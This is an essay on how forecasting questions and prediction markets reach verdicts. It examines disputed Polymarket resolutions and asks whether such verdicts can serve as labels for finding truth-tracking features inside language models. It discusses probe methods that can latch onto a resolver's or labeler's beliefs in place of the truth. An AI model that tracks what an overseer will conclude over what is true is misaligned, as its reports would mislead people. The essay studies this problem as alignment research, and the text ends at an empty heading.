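# Ambiguous and human-judged resolutions in forecasting questions

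## How forecasting questions are resolved and why their answers are used as labels

A forecasting question is a question about a future event that people answer with a probability, such as 30%, before anyone can know the outcome. Forecasting platforms combine these answers into one estimate and track who forecasts well. Prediction markets do something similar by selling claims that pay out if the event happens. In both cases, a resolver, which can be a person, committee, vote or program, must later decide what the answer was. The answer it records is the verdict.

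Researchers have recently begun using verdicts as a source of labels, meaning questions paired with answers they trust, for training and testing AI systems. Resolved forecasting questions look like a good source because nobody knew the answers when the questions opened, and the answers are now on record. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, these labels might help researchers work out which of several patterns inside a model corresponds to truth. How well that could work depends on what a verdict is and how it is reached.

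### From wording to score

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that awards points and is not a market, gives the past question "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" as an example. The wording leaves unclear which of the US government's unemployment rates to use, and a reader might wonder whether a single month at exactly 5.0% would settle the question. Such points belong in the resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as Yes or No and which sources decide it. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract because forecasters accept them as the terms of their scoring. Each question also has background text, but the criteria take precedence if the two conflict.

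Once the question opens, each participant enters a probability and may revise it until the closing date. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a running median that gives recent ones more weight. The closing date must be at least an hour before the resolution date, when the platform expects to have an answer, and the gap is often much longer. Events sometimes settle a question early, as a fall in unemployment could here. A moderator can then move the closing time back to a point when the answer was still uncertain, so that nobody earns points for forecasts made after the answer was known.

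To resolve a question, someone proposes an answer, and then someone decides whether it should become final. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) call these two jobs outcome acquisition and outcome validation in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. On some markets an outsider proposes the answer, and others may formally dispute it before it takes effect. At Metaculus the staff do both jobs. On one question, the unemployment rate dropped below 5% before the deadline, and the question resolved as No. Metaculus can revise a resolution if it later proves to have been wrong on the information available at the time. It can also annul a question, which closes it without a scored answer.

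Scores follow from the verdict. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (p − v)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to Yes, and v is the verdict, 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Someone who gave the unemployment question 30% would have scored (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better. A correct forecast made with full confidence scores 0, and answering 50% always scores 0.25. If Metaculus had recorded Yes, the same 30% forecast would have scored (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, because events affect the score only through the recorded verdict.

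A forecaster's score on one question is weak evidence of skill, so scores are usually averaged over many questions. Metaculus's own weighted aggregate averaged 0.107 on questions that resolved in 2021. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, report an average of 0.134 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on questions about late 2025. These averages do not show which forecaster is better, because the two sets of questions may differ a good deal in difficulty. Prediction markets pay traders instead of scoring them. According to Kalshi's *Market Settlement*, each contract on the winning side pays $1.

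### Four kinds of resolver

Staff are the most familiar kind of resolver. Only administrators can resolve public questions on Metaculus. Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on real-world events, names the deciding source in each contract's terms. According to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*, its markets team finalises the result, usually within a few hours of the outcome becoming known. On Manifold, a site where people trade mostly with play money, the person who created the question usually resolves it.

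Polymarket runs on a blockchain, where programs have no direct access to outside events such as elections or treaties. It therefore needs an oracle, a procedure that reports the outcome so that the market can pay out. Polymarket uses an oracle called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it. If somebody does, holders of UMA's token vote.

The newest resolver is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, gave each question to three copies of a web-searching agent built on Gemini 3 Pro and used a fourth agent, built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, when the three disagreed. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that resolving a question is closer to fact-checking than to forecasting, because a resolver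 has to establish whether something already happened, given evidence and criteria, while a forecaster needs well-judged probabilities for an uncertain future.

### Reading a yes-or-no answer out of a model

Alignment research faces a different shortage of trusted answers. To predict text, a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of many successive stages. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to properties of the text, such as whether a film review is favourable. Here, a feature is such a pattern that can be read as a yes-or-no answer to a question.

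The simplest kind of probe reads activations by multiplying each one by a weight, adding up the results and converting the total into a number between 0 and 1. Given a few thousand statements that people have labeled true or false, a computer can find weights that reproduce the labels. But if the people are mistaken, or cannot check a claim, a probe trained on their labels may learn their mistakes.

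Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without the marks. Their starting point was that truth has a structure most other features should lack: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their procedure, contrast-consistent search, is the best-known label-free method, meaning a way of finding a truth-like feature from consistency alone. It turns each question into a pair of statements, for instance "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activation of all the Yes versions from each Yes version, and does the same for the No versions, so that the bare presence of the word "Yes" or "No" no longer stands out. Finally it looks for probe weights that make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

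(a − (1 − b))² + min(a, b)²

where a is the probe's number for the Yes statement and b its number for the No statement. The first term penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities ought to add up to 1. The second penalises hedging, since without it a probe could answer 0.5 to everything and be perfectly consistent. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.9, which amounts to calling a statement and its negation both true, give 1.45. At no point does anyone tell the search which statement is correct.

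The probe worked better than many people expected. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put a string of wrong answers before each question, one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall.

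The procedure does not determine whether a probe's output of 1 means true or false, because a probe that gives 1 to every false statement and 0 to every true one satisfies both conditions as well as a probe that does the reverse. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both readings and used the more accurate one. Identifying it requires labels, though they also sketched a way to choose without them.

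### Why several features pass the same test

The ambiguity goes beyond the choice between a probe and its mirror image. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, a probe that tracks the property can achieve the best possible score. The proof constructs such a probe. If the property is whether the question mentions a river, the probe outputs 1 for the Yes statement and 0 for the No statement when it does, and the reverse when it does not. The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both penalties are zero, even though mentioning a river has nothing to do with which statement is true.

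This shows that such a probe can satisfy the conditions, but not that the search will find it or that the simple probe described above could express it, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The search's result in practice seems to depend on which feature is most prominent in the activations. To test this, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and ran several label-free methods on the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on whether the review was favourable dropped to 50%, which is chance level, and the methods often sorted the reviews by the added word. In a second experiment, they inserted a line giving the opinion of a character named Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert that everyone copies. The methods then recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

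Newer methods have done well on ordinary benchmarks, where the text does not end in an added word such as "Banana". *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches for a set of answers with no contradictions, in which the model can predict each answer from all the others. Training on these answers worked as well as training on correct labels for school mathematics and a test of common misconceptions. The method did no better than guessing when the target was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, a feature the model had no reason to connect with quality.

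More realistic distractions also cause trouble. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. Even when prompted about accuracy, nearly every method gave answers that agreed more with political leaning. These tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and a stronger one might do better, since Wen and colleagues found that their method improved with model size. Still, the result fits the pattern from 2023, in which many features satisfy the conditions and prominence determines which one the method finds.

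### Resolved predictions as the missing labels

A label-free method therefore lacks an outside way to choose among the features that pass. If only a few truth-like candidates remain, a modest number of trustworthy answers might be enough, and the proposal is to get them from forecasting. A researcher would take questions about events later than the model's training data, run the Yes and No versions of each through the model, and record each candidate feature's answer. Once the questions resolve, the candidate that agrees best with the resolutions would become the preferred reading of truth, to be used on questions that nobody can check.

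Answers to forecasting questions are useful as labels because they did not exist when the model was trained or when the question was written. The model therefore cannot have read the answer, and the question writer cannot have entered a mistaken opinion as the label. Whenever events surprise people, a feature that only repeats what they believed at the time will give the wrong answer.

Parts of this have already been tried. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train a language model to forecast using only outcomes that became known after the questions resolved, while restricting it to information from before. They train the model's stated probabilities, so they do not have to choose among internal features. Canavan and colleagues tested a selection step in one of their methods, scoring many candidate probes on simple comparisons of size with known answers and giving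 more weight to those that did well. Combining probes helped on some datasets, including the PolitiFact one, but did not reliably remove the problem. Forecasting labels would instead come from hard questions, which may be closer to those on which the chosen feature will have to perform.

The supply is small, however. OpenForecaster, a project that trains language models to forecast, judged real future events too slow as training data because the first useful signal takes weeks. Bosse and colleagues drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts and kept 1,499 after filtering. They wrote the questions around the start of October 2025 and had to wait until January 2026 to resolve them. Only questions on which two candidate features disagree help to choose between them, so if the features agree on 190 questions out of 200, the choice rests on the other ten. Even those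 ten can mislead by chance, because an event that deserved a 70% forecast fails to happen three times in ten.

Unlike "Are cats mammals?", some forecasting questions also have no settled answer, but the penalty for hedging still pushes a probe towards a confident Yes or No. *Does It Know?* proposes a variant of contrast-consistent search with a third category for uncertain statements, and a dataset of dated news facts from which a researcher can select those later than a given model's training data. The third category might help with questions that end in annulment, but it would not change the labels on the remaining questions.

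Each label records what a resolver concluded after reading some evidence against some criteria, though researchers commonly treat it as fact. *Martingale Score* (2025) states that forecasting questions "come with ground truth labels once resolved". *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) takes its "ground truth" from an AI search service and puts the service's error rate below 5%. When Bosse and colleagues checked their automated resolver, they compared it with one expert forecaster's careful reading of 100 questions. The difference between a resolver's conclusion and the fact hardly matters for an unemployment rate, since anyone can look up the figure. But it can matter when researchers use labels to choose between features of a model. Suppose one feature tracks whether the event happened and another tracks what the resolver will conclude. The labels cannot separate them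 on questions where they give the same answer. Where they differ, the label matches the second feature, so a researcher who keeps the feature that matches the most labels will have counted those questions against the one that tracks the truth.

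## The event, the written criteria and the verdict

Once the deadline has passed on a question such as "Will Strategy sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026?", people can ask three separate things: whether the company sold any bitcoin by then, in the ordinary sense of the words; whether what it did satisfies the written criteria; and whether the resolver ruled Yes. On most questions the answers agree, and people can treat them as one. On the Metaculus unemployment question, for instance, the rate fell below 5%, the criteria covered that case, and Metaculus recorded No.

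The event and the written criteria can also lead to different answers. Polymarket once asked whether the Department of Government Efficiency, a US cost-cutting body with ties to Elon Musk, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. The criteria relied on the total shown on a tracking website. According to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026), the site showed more than $3 billion, but the total rested on false claims by the department. A resolver who followed the criteria literally would have had to rule Yes, regardless of how much the department had really cut.

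The Strategy question, also a real Polymarket contract, is a useful case because hardly anyone disputes the event. People disagreed about what the criteria required, and the verdict contradicted what had happened.

### A sale in May, disclosed in June

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a US company that holds more than 840,000 bitcoin and had a reputation for never selling. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether it would sell any by a given date. *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* (Cross, 2026) reproduces the criteria. A contract would resolve Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the date in the title, and No otherwise. The main sources would be information from the company and "on-chain data", the public record of bitcoin transfers, but credible reporting would also count. The criteria did not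 specify when this information had to appear.

Strategy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 1 June, lists 32 bitcoin sold between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million. A footnote gives the cut-off for these figures as 4 p.m. Eastern time on 31 May, so the sales were over nearly eight hours before the contract's deadline. The news was public by 8:09 the next morning, about eight hours after the deadline, according to the time on The Block's *Michael Saylor's Strategy sells 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million* (2026).

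Polymarket had left the May contract open for trading. Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment firm that held Yes shares, describes what followed in a note to clients. When traders saw the filing, the price of a Yes share rose from about 10 cents to about 80, and one buyer bought roughly 700,000 shares at around 76 cents. At 1 p.m. Polymarket wrote on the contract's page that no source had confirmed a sale within the contract's period, and added, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Within seconds the price of a Yes share fell below a cent.

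Someone then posted a bond of about $750 and proposed No, and someone else posted the same amount to dispute it. A second proposal of No was also disputed, which sent the question to a vote of UMA token holders, and the contract resolved No. Reports of the amount traded range from more than $60 million in The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) to $301 million in Galaxy's note.

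The prices on 1 June show how much the verdict could differ from the event. Since winning shares pay a dollar, the price of a Yes share is roughly the probability that traders give to a Yes ruling. After the filing there was little reason to doubt the sale itself, so the 20 cents by which the price fell short of a dollar must mostly have reflected doubt about the ruling. The price fell by nearly 80 cents when Polymarket added its note, though nothing about the sale had changed. A forecaster who had said 80% that morning would have a Brier score of 0.64 on the question, compared with 0.04 if the verdict had been Yes.

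Two other contracts in the series, for 30 June and 31 December, resolved Yes without a dispute. The June contract, whose text appears on Struct's *microstrategy sells any bitcoin by june 30 2026*, has the same criteria as the May one. Coin Insider's *Polymarket Splits Strategy BTC Sale Markets* (2026) points out that the resolvers reached opposite verdicts based on the same filing and the same 32 bitcoin.

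### Did the sale satisfy the criteria?

The wording favours Yes. The test is whether the company "sells", and the clause about sources specifies where the information should come from but not when it must appear. Cross also quotes a rule in Polymarket's documentation that clarifications "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". One trader, who put his loss at $500,000, argued that if a sale had to be public by the deadline, the answer was already fixed at midnight on 31 May, and Polymarket had no reason to let people go on trading the next day.

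The case for No starts from the list of sources. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that traders on that side argued nobody had made the information public until after the deadline. Galaxy grants that this can be a good-faith position, since a market cannot resolve on information that does not yet exist. Also, if late evidence always counted, no resolver could ever safely rule No, because a sale made in May might come to light a year later.

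That is a good reason to have some cut-off for evidence, but not to set it at the same minute as the event's deadline. Waiting one day would have been enough here. Galaxy called the note a retroactive change of the rules, and although Galaxy had money at stake, the text of the criteria supports that claim.

The No camp's reading is coherent. A single rule, "the company sells bitcoin and this becomes public by the date in the title", gives No for May and Yes for June and December. But the contract did not include that rule.

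### Evidence that arrives late

Polymarket took the opposite position on late evidence in another market, on whether a strike that met the criteria had occurred. According to Polymarket Guide, an online account of such disputes, users disputed the resolution and asked the platform for guidance. One hour before voting began, Polymarket clarified that information published after the deadline could still decide the answer, but it did not indicate which answer was right.

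Most participants accepted that later information should count. Some still wanted an intermediate rule that counted only evidence that existed when someone proposed the answer. Others suggested settling the contract as unknown, with an even split, because people disagreed widely about whether any strike met the criteria.

These rules give different results for the Strategy sale. If information published after the deadline counts, the filing makes the answer Yes. Under the note that Polymarket added, the answer is No. Under the intermediate rule, the answer depends on when the first proposal came in, and accounts of that conflict. Protos reports that No was proposed before anyone had noticed the filing, while Galaxy reports that it was proposed after the 1 p.m. note.

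The strike market's criteria may have differed from the Strategy market's in a way that justified the different treatment. Even so, a trader who used one market's resolution to predict the other's would have lost money.

It is also unclear who was deciding. Some users in the strike dispute thought Polymarket should leave such points to UMA's voters. Officially it does, since a clarification is only "additional context" for the voters to consider. Galaxy thinks this makes little difference, because UMA voters have never overturned a clarification.

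### Can a verdict be wrong?

Many traders said that the Strategy verdict was wrong. Whether a verdict can be wrong depends on whether it reports the answer or creates it. A witness's statement is a report, so it is mistaken if the facts differ from it. But a registrar with the proper authority cannot be mistaken about whether a couple are married, because the registrar's pronouncement marries them.

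A remark by Liu and colleagues seems to support the idea that the verdict determines the correct answer. They write that in systems such as UMA, where a vote is final, "the winning vote itself defines the protocol-correct outcome". If an attacker controls the vote, the system provides no way to appeal on the grounds that the result is false.

But a verdict can be "protocol-correct" and still be wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a vote to settle a question about a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States, which they regard as a plain failure of settlement. They also propose a second tier of reviewers, who would identify incorrect votes and take away the stake behind them. The reviewers could do this only if something other than the vote determined which votes were incorrect.

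The philosopher H. L. A. Hart addressed a very similar problem about courts in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Some legal theorists had claimed that the law is whatever the courts say it is, because nobody can overrule the highest court. Hart used the example of a game to answer them in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*.

When a game has a scoring rule but no official scorer, the players apply the rule themselves and mostly agree. If they then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, the score is in one sense whatever the scorer says it is, because no other opinion affects the result. But the scoring rule has not changed and the scorer has a duty to apply it, so the rulings are, in Hart's terms, final but not infallible. If a drunk, careless or dishonest scorer records a run in cricket when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong.

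Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer in that game cannot make a mistaken ruling, because no other rule determines the correct score.

The two games also differ in what players do when they call out a score. In the ordinary game, a player who says "that was a run" is applying the scoring rule, as the scorer does but without the scorer's authority, so the player has not made a failed prediction if the scorer disagrees. In scorer's discretion, a player can only predict the scorer's ruling. This matters for forecasting because a forecast could be about the event or about the resolver's ruling, and the verdict alone does not show which the forecaster meant.

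Hart adds two qualifications. First, every rule has a core of clear cases and a fringe where its wording does not settle the answer, and on the fringe the scorer has to choose. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Hart kept this view in the second edition of *The Concept of Law*, holding that judges make some law in the gaps but that their freedom is limited. Second, a game survives occasional bad rulings, but if the scorer disregards the rule often enough and the players put up with it, they are playing scorer's discretion instead.

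A verdict raises a further puzzle because it creates a fact. A person whom a court has convicted is legally guilty and faces all the consequences. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a paper on judicial decisions, discusses the philosopher John Searle's view that an umpire's "You are out" both describes a fact and brings it about. The legal theorist Dick Ruiter saw a problem with this view. If convicting an innocent person makes that person guilty, then the judge's statement is true and no conviction can be false.

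According to the paper, a guilty ruling has two roles. It ends the dispute between the prosecution and the defence, so the person counts as guilty. It is also a claim that may be false, and the judge must support it with reasons to anyone who challenges it. A false ruling stays in force until somebody overturns it. The same account works for prediction markets. A verdict of No means that No shares pay a dollar, but it doesn't determine whether a company kept its bitcoin.

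### The Strategy verdict under both views

If the verdict determines the correct answer, then No became correct when the vote ended, and the people who bought Yes at 76 cents failed to predict the vote. This accurately describes the payments, and some traders also talk this way. Cross quotes one who said that disputes are often less about what happened than about how the largest blocs will vote.

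However, the resolvers did not behave as if they were playing scorer's discretion. According to Protos, token holders defended their position by pointing out that the announcement had come after the deadline. Hart treats readiness to justify a decision by a rule as the main evidence that someone is following one. The justification may have been a pretence, which Hart allows for, and some voters may have had money on the outcome. But even a pretence appeals to a standard that exists apart from the vote.

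Crypto Valley Journal (2026) lists three options for the voters. They could choose No if they read the criteria as referring to the announcement, Yes if they read them as referring to the event, or "Too Early". The No and Yes options each depend on an interpretation of the criteria, which can be mistaken.

If the verdict is a report of the event, it is false according to the company's own filing. It is probably also mistaken as a report of what the criteria required, though that is less certain because the criteria left out the point the outcome depended on. Someone could argue that this omission put the case on Hart's fringe, where the resolver had to choose. I think it was closer to the core, because the contract so plainly depends on selling.

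People outside the vote have also treated the verdict as something that can be wrong. By July two investors had sued Polymarket, claiming that it resolved the contract wrongly although Strategy had disclosed the sale, according to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026). Polymarket itself once acted as if a final verdict could be mistaken. In 2024, after a UMA ruling on whether Barron Trump was involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT, it compensated the traders who had held Yes. According to Galaxy, the platform paid refunds because it cannot reverse a final resolution.

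### A case of plain fraud

The Strategy criteria had a gap, but the criteria in this invented example do not. A contract asks whether the temperature at a certain airport will reach 30°C on 1 July, and names the national weather service as the only source. The service publishes a reading of 34°C. With the answer known, shares in No sell for 2 cents each. A group buys a million of them for $20,000, gathers a majority of the votes and rules No. It collects $1 million, less whatever the votes cost. Liu and colleagues describe this incentive in general terms. Once the outcome is clear, the losing shares are nearly worthless, so anyone who can control the vote can buy them cheaply and redeem them in full.

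If the verdict determines the correct answer, then No was the correct answer about the airport. Someone who accepts this can still say that the group did wrong, because buying votes is corrupt whatever the result. But if a rival group had bought the majority and voted Yes, the corruption would have been the same, and everyone who held Yes would have received the dollar they were owed. To explain why the fraudulent No injured people in a way that a fraudulent Yes would not have, one has to say that Yes was the right answer before anybody voted.

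So a single verdict doesn't determine the correct answer in a market with written criteria, but verdicts could come to do so across a whole market. If rulings like the one on the airport were common and people went on trading, a share would be a bet only on how the voters would rule, and it would be pointless to call a ruling mistaken. Galaxy raises a similar worry about Polymarket, arguing that when resolutions diverge from events, prices start to measure how the platform will interpret its own rules. The Strategy contract is one example of this, which isn't enough to show how common it is.

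### What "truth" refers to

From here on, a statement is "true" if what it describes happened, in the ordinary sense of its words, whatever the resolver recorded. "Strategy sold bitcoin by 31 May 2026" is true. "The May contract resolved No" is also true, but it describes the verdict. A verdict is "correct" if it applies the written criteria properly. A correct verdict can still misstate the event, as a Yes based on the inflated total of contract cuts would have done.

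Some of the wording in a question's criteria defines the event, for example by specifying which unemployment rate the question is about. These definitions are part of the statement, and its truth depends on them. Other wording specifies where the resolver should look or when to stop looking, and it doesn't affect whether the event took place. The rule that a sale must be public by the deadline is of this second kind, at least in a contract that asks about selling. Sometimes the wording doesn't settle what counts as the event, as when UMA's voters had to decide whether an outfit worn by Ukraine's President Zelenskyy was a suit. In such cases there may be no true answer for the verdict to match.

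A researcher who turns the verdicts on the May and June contracts into labels gets "no sale by 31 May" and "a sale by 30 June". The labels are consistent with each other, and together they imply that Strategy sold its bitcoin in June. But the filing shows that the sales were over by 4 p.m. on 31 May, so the May label is false. Comparing the two labels would not reveal the error, so the researcher would have to check the filing.

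## Why written criteria fail to settle some questions

The Strategy contract for May went to a vote because its criteria did not specify when evidence of a sale had to appear. Criteria can also fail because a word has no sharp boundary, events take a form the author did not foresee, the facts stay unknown or contested, or the chosen source is wrong. Anyone who wants to use verdicts as labels needs to tell these failures apart, because some of them leave no fact that could make a label false.

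### The clairvoyance test

Question writers have a standard way to check their wording, which comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. A question passes if an imaginary clairvoyant who can see the whole future could answer it without asking what it means. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit the test to the psychologist Philip Tetlock and include "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" among the questions that struggle with it. Countries now seldom declare war and often call the fighting a police action or a special military operation, so even a clairvoyant who could see every shot fired would have to ask which of these count as war.

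The clairvoyant test is useful only if the clairvoyant answers from the events and the criteria alone. The resolver will eventually record some verdict on every question, so a clairvoyant who could foresee it would have an answer even to badly worded questions.

Written criteria can also have gaps that matter only if events unfold in a certain way. The criteria for the Strategy question had no rule about late evidence, but this mattered only because the sale came so close to the deadline. If Strategy had announced a sale on 20 May, nobody would have needed such a rule.

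### A word with no sharp boundary

Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. During that period he wore a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked traditional elements such as a matching set or a tie (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). The market's first answer, on 1 July, was Yes, but after nine days and several disputes the final verdict was No (The Defiant, *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*). People had traded $242 million by then, more than half of it in the last six days, when the contract should already have settled. The period was over and the photographs were public, so those late trades were mostly bets on the ruling.

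A menswear expert told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one. Both claims can be true. The clairvoyant could see the cut of the jacket and read every caption that newspapers would print under the photographs, but would still have to ask whether "suit" had its technical or everyday meaning.

If the criteria had specified which sense of the word they meant, the verdict could have been wrong. They didn't, so the natural view is that there was no fact for it to get wrong. Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, hold instead that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. On their view a verdict about the suit could be false, but nobody could ever show that it was, so the view doesn't help a researcher who wants to check labels.

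The verdict was still fairly predictable. In May, UMA had settled the same question about a similar outfit and had not counted it as a suit. That ruling gave traders good reason to expect No again, though it added no information about the clothes. On a question like this, a feature can track the coming verdict even though there may be no true answer for it to track.

Question writers sometimes cause disputes by adding a vague word meant to prevent them. Another Polymarket contract asked whether a livestreamer known as Clavicular would announce that he and his partner were expecting a baby, and it required the announcement to be "credible", presumably to exclude jokes and stunts. He made an announcement, and critics said that it was not credible. UMA's voters ruled that it was, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished.

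### A case the author did not foresee

The same report describes a spring 2026 contract on whether Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, would reach a cease-fire. One trader, Garrick Wilhelm, bet $567 on No because he thought Hezbollah would never agree. Israel then reached a truce with the government of Lebanon. Some traders argued that this counted as a deal with Hezbollah, but Wilhelm, who had read the rules, disagreed. UMA token holders cast 87% of their votes for the view that the truce covered Hezbollah, so Wilhelm lost his bet.

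Here a clairvoyant who could see who signed the truce, what Hezbollah's leaders thought of it and when the firing stopped would still have to decide whether a cease-fire between Israel and Hezbollah needs Hezbollah's consent. Wilhelm bet on the assumption that it does. Someone who wanted to know whether the rockets would stop might think it doesn't, since a truce that binds Hezbollah in practice would stop them equally well.

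In a case like this, if any other clause in the criteria makes consent necessary or irrelevant, one answer is correct and the voters could have got it wrong. If no clause does, the case lies on what Hart called the fringe of a rule, and the voters had to choose. An 87% majority doesn't show which of these happened, because voters can agree whether they are applying the criteria or deciding something the criteria leave open.

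The Iran contract is harder, because its author had thought about temporary truces and tried to exclude them. Polymarket asked whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June 2026. The criteria, which appear in Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?*, required an agreement that "explicitly indicates" that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or that uses equivalent language to signal a lasting end. They excluded "explicitly temporary" agreements, such as an extension of the two-week ceasefire announced on 7 April.

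On the weekend before the deadline, the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding that did not clearly fit either description. Supporters of Yes pointed to statements about an "immediate and permanent termination of military operations", according to the Daily Tribune's *Crypto bettors divided over U.S.-Iran peace agreement* (2026). Supporters of No said the memorandum reopened the Strait of Hormuz, a major shipping route, for only 60 days, and that nobody had signed a formal document. Dina (2026) describes the memorandum as an interim agreement in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

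More than 99% of the voting power backed Yes while the vote was still open, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*. The contract closed as Yes. Struct lists the same result for an otherwise similar contract with a deadline of 30 June.

Part of this disagreement was about what the 60 days applied to, which is a question of fact. The Turkish report *Trump'ın tek bir cümlesi Polymarket'teki 120 milyon dolarlık pazarı karıştırdı* says critics described a 60-day ceasefire. But in NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе*, the losing traders object that the parties promised to negotiate for 60 days towards a final agreement. If the halt in fighting was due to expire, the agreement was explicitly temporary and the Yes resolution was incorrect. If the time limit applied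 only to the talks, the case for Yes is much stronger. The clairvoyant could check this, as could someone with the text of the memorandum.

The losing traders also pointed out that the formal signing took place on 17 June, two days late. This is a weaker objection, because the criteria required the countries to "agree", and governments can agree before they sign.

Fighting later resumed. President Trump had told reporters on 17 June that he would start bombing again if he did not like how things went, and by early July, after US strikes and Iranian attacks on shipping, he had declared the framework over, as Frances reports in *US Iran Prediction Market Odds Hit 97%*. This does not make the verdict incorrect, because the criteria concerned what the agreement indicated, and it included a promise to stop fighting for good even though that promise was later broken. But a researcher who turns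 the contract's title into a label gets "the United States and Iran agreed to a permanent peace deal by 15 June 2026", marked true. Many people would now call that statement false because they would expect a permanent peace deal to bring peace, while the criteria defined such a deal by its language.

### Facts that stay unknown or contested

Some questions have a clear meaning but an answer that nobody can find out. Suppose a contract asks whether two heads of government will speak by telephone before 1 July, and they do so in secret and never mention it. A clairvoyant would answer Yes, but the resolver finds no evidence and rules No. The clairvoyance test does not catch such questions because it checks whether a question's meaning is clear, not whether evidence of the answer will be available. That is presumably why Metaculus separately advises question writers to choose authoritative sources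 and to plan for a source that stops publishing.

Even when an event either happened or didn't, a question about it can be resolved incorrectly without anyone noticing. These errors are probably more often a false No than a false Yes. Polymarket's criteria commonly describe what would count as Yes and add that the market will otherwise resolve to No, so an event that nobody can confirm tends to produce a No. A false Yes requires a convincing report of an event that did not happen.

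The number of people who had caught COVID-19 by a given day is definite, but nobody knows it. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, ran a public dashboard of questions about how many cases and deaths "will be reported/estimated" as of 31 March 2021, with Johns Hopkins University as the source. The wording seemed clear until limited testing opened a large gap between the reported and estimated totals. Forecasters then had to spend part of their effort predicting which total the resolver would use. The wording didn't specify one, so even a clairvoyant who knew both would have had to ask which to give.

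When a fact is contested, people may disagree about the evidence or about how to describe it. In the strike market described earlier, some of the argument was about whether any strike met the criteria, and better evidence about the strikes might have helped. More evidence would not settle who was president of Venezuela in 2020, when both Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó claimed the office. People already knew who controlled the ministries and which governments recognised whom. As with the suit, the clairvoyant would ask what the question's author meant by "president".

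### A source that departs from reality

Question writers often tie a question to one published source to avoid arguments over how it should resolve. Polymarket's contract on the Department of Government Efficiency, for example, relied on a tracking website, but the site's total, which passed $3 billion, was inflated.

The clairvoyant could answer both "What will the tracker show?" and "How much will the department cut?" without asking for clarification, but the answers differ. Of the four failures, this is the one where a verdict can most clearly be factually wrong, even if the criteria work exactly as written.

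A source can also fail by staying silent. Tradesports, an early prediction exchange, once ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace by a certain date, with the US Department of Defense as the confirming source. North Korea launched a missile, but the department treated the details as intelligence and would not confirm them, so the exchange ruled No. The contract's rules required confirmation for a Yes, and the exchange told traders that they were obliged to know this.

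A researcher could fix such a label by rewriting the statement as "The tracker showed more than $3 billion," which is true whatever the department did. But the new label is less useful because a truth feature and a verdict feature should both give Yes, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

### One halftime show, two contracts

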